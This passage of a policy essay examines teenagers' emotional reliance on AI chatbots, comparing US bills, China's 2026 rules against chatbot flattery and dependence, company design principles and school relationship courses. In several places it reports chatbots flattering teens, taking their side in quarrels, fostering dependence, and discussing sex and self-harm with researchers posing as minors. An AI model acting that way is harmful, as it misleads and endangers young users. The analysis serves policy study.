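Caroline Figueroa (2026), a doctor who interviews teenagers about AI, points out in *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond* that most teenagers already understand what the notice tells them. (Jennifer Figueroa, who co-wrote the Arizona State article, is a different person.) A boy can know he is talking to software and still believe it when it tells him his girlfriend is being unreasonable.

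Some state laws also restrict manipulative design and unpredictable rewards for minors, which could reduce heavy use. But none of the usual provisions JCOTS lists requires a chatbot to mention the other person's side of a quarrel or suggest talking to them.

California has since gone further. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 laws to protect children from technology (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). They include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A limit is stronger than a reminder because it can end the conversation. It is better suited to preventing long evenings with a chatbot than a habit of asking one for two minutes before every difficult text.

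The laws may also miss some of the products teenagers use. Industry representatives got smart speakers and video games exempted from SB 243, and many advocacy groups then withdrew their support. JCOTS warns that long lists of exemptions in such laws could end up excluding mainstream chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are still trying to shape state rules to exclude some of their key products.

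Enforcement is another weak point. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws alongside their other consumer protection work, often with too few staff. Phrases such as "reasonable efforts" leave companies room to argue. Courts may also have to decide whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech, and whether users have a right to receive them. A law requiring chatbots to flatter less would be more open to a free speech challenge than one requiring them to show a suicide hotline number, because the first would affect what they tell people about ordinary matters.

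Legislators understandably started with suicide. Bereaved parents watched the Senate committee vote on the GUARD Act, whereas nobody can identify a particular teenager who failed to learn how to apologise because of a chatbot. Dependence has begun to appear in federal proposals, though. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, and Curtis included "unhealthy emotional dependence" in what parents need protection from, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

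The SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study that follows minors and examines how chatbots affect their mental health. If the researchers also measured how the minors got on with friends and family, the study could supply much of the missing evidence. The bill would also stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers, so there might be fewer rules in place while the study is under way.

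According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals in August, some of them on chatbots. The proposals conflict with a House package that several senators have called "toothless".

### China's rule on flattery

China has written the concern about relationships into its rules. Five government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. The duties that bear on relationships, as they appear in the law firm City-Yuwa's full translation, are these:

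- Article 8 forbids companies to pander to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships.
- Article 10 forbids them to make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
- Article 14 forbids them to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. For other human-like services, children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent.
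- Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent notice that the content comes from AI if a user shows signs of excessive dependence.
- Article 19 requires an easy way to leave, and forbids companies to keep the conversation going when a user asks to stop.

Articles 8 and 10 protect users of every age. Between them they address both of the Arizona State researchers' risks, displacement and unrealistic expectations.

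However, Article 8 may be hard to use because it can be read as one offence with three parts. A regulator would then have to show that a company flattered a user, that the user became dependent as a result, and that this harmed a real relationship. Researchers have struggled to establish these links even with experiments. Article 10 avoids this problem because it concerns the company's aims, but those may also be hard to prove, since few companies would put in writing that they aim to replace their users' friends.

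The rules also exempt services for answering questions, work and study, as long as these don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this scope as much narrower than that of China's general rules on generative AI. Because the exemption depends on what a service does, a study assistant that comforts the same pupil every night might lose it, while one that gives her a blunt opinion of her best friend twice a month would probably keep it.

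Fines are small for a large company. They run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) if a company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if users' lives or health are harmed. Regulators can also make a company stop providing the service, which is a bigger threat.

Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared a draft of these measures with the laws of New York and California. She argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide how close to get to it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. By contrast, she says, Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships as well. This is slightly oversimplified, because California also restricts sexual content and requires break reminders, but it describes the main difference between the two sets of rules.

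In *AI成青少年“聊天搭子”？* (2026), a report from the People's Daily health news service (人民日报健康客户端), the Beijing therapist Shi Daoming makes much the same argument as Ha, warning that teenagers used to frictionless conversation lose chances to practise handling conflict. Shi also observes that most of the young patients who confide in AI already had emotional or psychiatric problems, and that other children generally didn't accept them. A rule against flattery could make their chatbots more honest, but it wouldn't help them make friends.

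### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Companies can also set their own rules. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. One principle is to encourage offline relationships and point teenagers to people they can trust. This addresses displacement more directly than any duty in SB 243. How much it helps depends on whether ChatGPT follows it when a teenager describes an ordinary quarrel, and on whether OpenAI correctly identifies her as a teenager.

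In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 article in JAMA Pediatrics, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker argue that chatbots for minors should seem less human. They propose that a product should build rapport only for a specific purpose, such as tutoring or therapy, and never build attachment for its own sake. Under this proposal, a tutoring program could encourage a pupil who is about to give up on fractions, but it shouldn't tell her that it missed her over the weekend. They also want companies to limit features such as notifications and leaderboards, and to provide support that teaches young people skills instead of making them dependent.

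JCOTS proposes settings that would put some of this into practice. The standard version of a chatbot would limit flattery, avoid personal pronouns and simulated empathy, and refuse romantic conversation. Adults could lift some of these restrictions through an account, while minors' accounts would block intimate features by default.

The Arizona State researchers want chatbots to direct teenagers back to other people, and Figueroa wants the law to require it. How a chatbot does this probably matters a lot, because teenagers would soon stop noticing a line at the end of every reply telling them to talk to a trusted adult. The chatbot could instead ask a question that calls for a plan, such as "When will you next see her?" It would also need to recognise when the obvious person to talk to is the wrong one, for instance if a girl is afraid of her father.

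Another proposal is for a teenager to rehearse one conversation, get feedback and stop. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted had more confidence in systems with a clear purpose like this than in open-ended companionship. Her synthesis draws on consultations, a two-day workshop that tried out responses to realistic teenage scenarios, and a policy forum, so it records expert opinion rather than evidence of what works. Because Ha and Kim both contributed to it, it isn't independent support for their views.

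Researchers have tested parts of these proposals, mostly on adults.

| Proposal | Closest test so far |
|---|---|
| Seem less human | Children aged 11 to 15 read a plainer chatbot's replies in the study by Kim's team. Adults who used colder versions for a month saw the chatbot less as a friend, but were no less lonely. |
| Flatter less | Adults who used a neutral chatbot for three weeks were slightly more satisfied with their social lives than those who used a flattering one. |
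| Forget earlier conversations | Adults became less comfortable asking friends for advice whether or not the chatbot remembered them. |
| Offer practice with an end point | Small trials of training programs such as Noora and Rehearsal improved specific skills. |
| Prompt the user to talk to someone | Apparently no trial has checked whether teenagers then do so. |
| Suggest a break | Apparently no trial has checked whether this leads to more time with people. |

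JCOTS suggests that minors' chatbots shouldn't keep data between chats. That protects minors' privacy, but the experiment's result on memory gives no sign that it would keep them talking to friends. It could even make that harder, since a chatbot with no record of yesterday's conversation can't ask whether a teenager spoke to her friend.

The two measures that nobody seems to have tested would be easy to test. A company could randomly choose half of the teenage users who ask its chatbot about a quarrel, and have the chatbot finish by helping them plan a conversation with the other person. A week later, it could ask both groups whether they had talked to that person. Some American states have made break reminders compulsory without an experiment of this kind.

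### Lessons at school

The Arizona State researchers also want more relationship education. The trial evidence for it is better than the evidence for any chatbot rule, although the trials came before ChatGPT.

The Fourth R, one of the best-known programmes, is a course of 21 lessons on healthy relationships, sexual health and substance use, in which pupils practise skills through exercises such as role-play. In a Canadian trial published in 2009, David Wolfe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 schools, with 1,722 pupils aged 14 and 15, to teach the course or continue their usual health classes. Two and a half years later, 7.4% of pupils from the Fourth R schools reported having been physically violent towards a partner, compared with 9.8% of those from the other schools.

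That is one fewer violent pupil for roughly every 42 who took the course. The result was barely statistically significant, and almost all of the benefit was among boys, whose rate of dating violence was 2.7% with the course and 7.1% without it. The finding is still notable because dating violence is the most serious harm in the Arizona State warning and the one with the weakest evidence linking it to chatbots. The trial doesn't show whether pupils got better at handling ordinary quarrels.

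The best-known evidence on everyday skills is a 2011 review by Joseph Durlak and colleagues, which combined results from 213 school programmes in social and emotional learning for pupils aged 5 to 18. Compared with pupils who hadn't taken part, participants improved their social and emotional skills by 0.57 standard deviations and their positive behaviour towards others by 0.24. The gap suggests that pupils use only part of what they learn. Still, 0.24 is larger than most of the effects researchers have found from changing how a chatbot behaves.

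A course also reaches teenagers whatever app they use, and it helps those who never use one. It can't do much for a teenager who learns how to apologise but has no friends. Radesky and colleagues advise doctors to look for the underlying difficulty when teenagers seek company from AI, such as poor social skills or a lack of friends, and to help these teenagers find offline activities that match their interests.

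Schools aren't well prepared to notice a problem. In the survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, only one in ten teachers of grades 6 to 12 had received training or information on what to do if they suspected a student's AI use was harmful. Yet 31% of the high-school students said they had talked to AI for personal reasons on a device or program that their school provided.

Pupils mostly learn about the rules for using AI. Three-quarters of the children in Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) said their school had discussed what they may use AI for, but only just over half had learned how to use it safely. Nearly half had never talked to their parents about AI safety. In one useful half-hour lesson, a teacher could have pupils give a chatbot each side of the same quarrel and compare its verdicts.

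### A ban or guided use?

Common Sense Media holds that AI companionship is "not safe for anyone under 18". One reason for keeping minors away is acute danger, since researchers posing as teenagers have easily got companions to discuss sex and self-harm. Another is the risk to development. Stanford Medicine warns that companions can reinforce distorted ideas of intimacy and boundaries in teenagers who are still forming their own, and give them a way to avoid social challenges. Companies profit when users come back, so supporters of a ban have little reason to expect them to fix these problems voluntarily. JCOTS draws a similar lesson from social media, where voluntary commitments did little.

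The Arizona State researchers prefer guided use and think AI can help teenagers who have trouble getting support elsewhere. Figueroa adds that some of her interviewees ask AI to explain a friend's or parent's point of view, which keeps arguments from escalating. But she takes dependence seriously. When she asked a 15-year-old boy what he would have done about his health symptoms without a chatbot, he said he would probably have asked his mother, as he used to about everything.

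Ambrose also opposes blanket bans and wants better parental controls, more transparency and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls can discourage some of the teenagers who may need AI most from using it. China's measures require companies to let parents see an overview of how their child uses a service, and American proposals include parent dashboards. If a parent might see the topic, a gay teenager who hasn't come out may stop asking for advice, and so may a girl who wants help with her mother's drinking.

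The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are largely talking about different uses. Common Sense Media objects to AI as a companion, and a school could ban companions while teaching pupils to use ChatGPT sensibly. The evidence gives little reason to think most teenagers would lose much if they couldn't have an AI girlfriend. They would lose more if lawmakers defined companions so broadly that a general-purpose chatbot had to refuse every question about a friend.

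A ban is hard to judge in the case of an isolated 14-year-old who confides only in his AI companion. Supporters expect that losing the companion would give him more reason to approach other people, while opponents expect that he would be lonelier or find an app with weaker safeguards. Character.AI's decision to bar minors from open-ended chat gave researchers a chance to test these predictions by asking former users whether they saw more of their friends, moved to another chatbot or had nobody to talk to.
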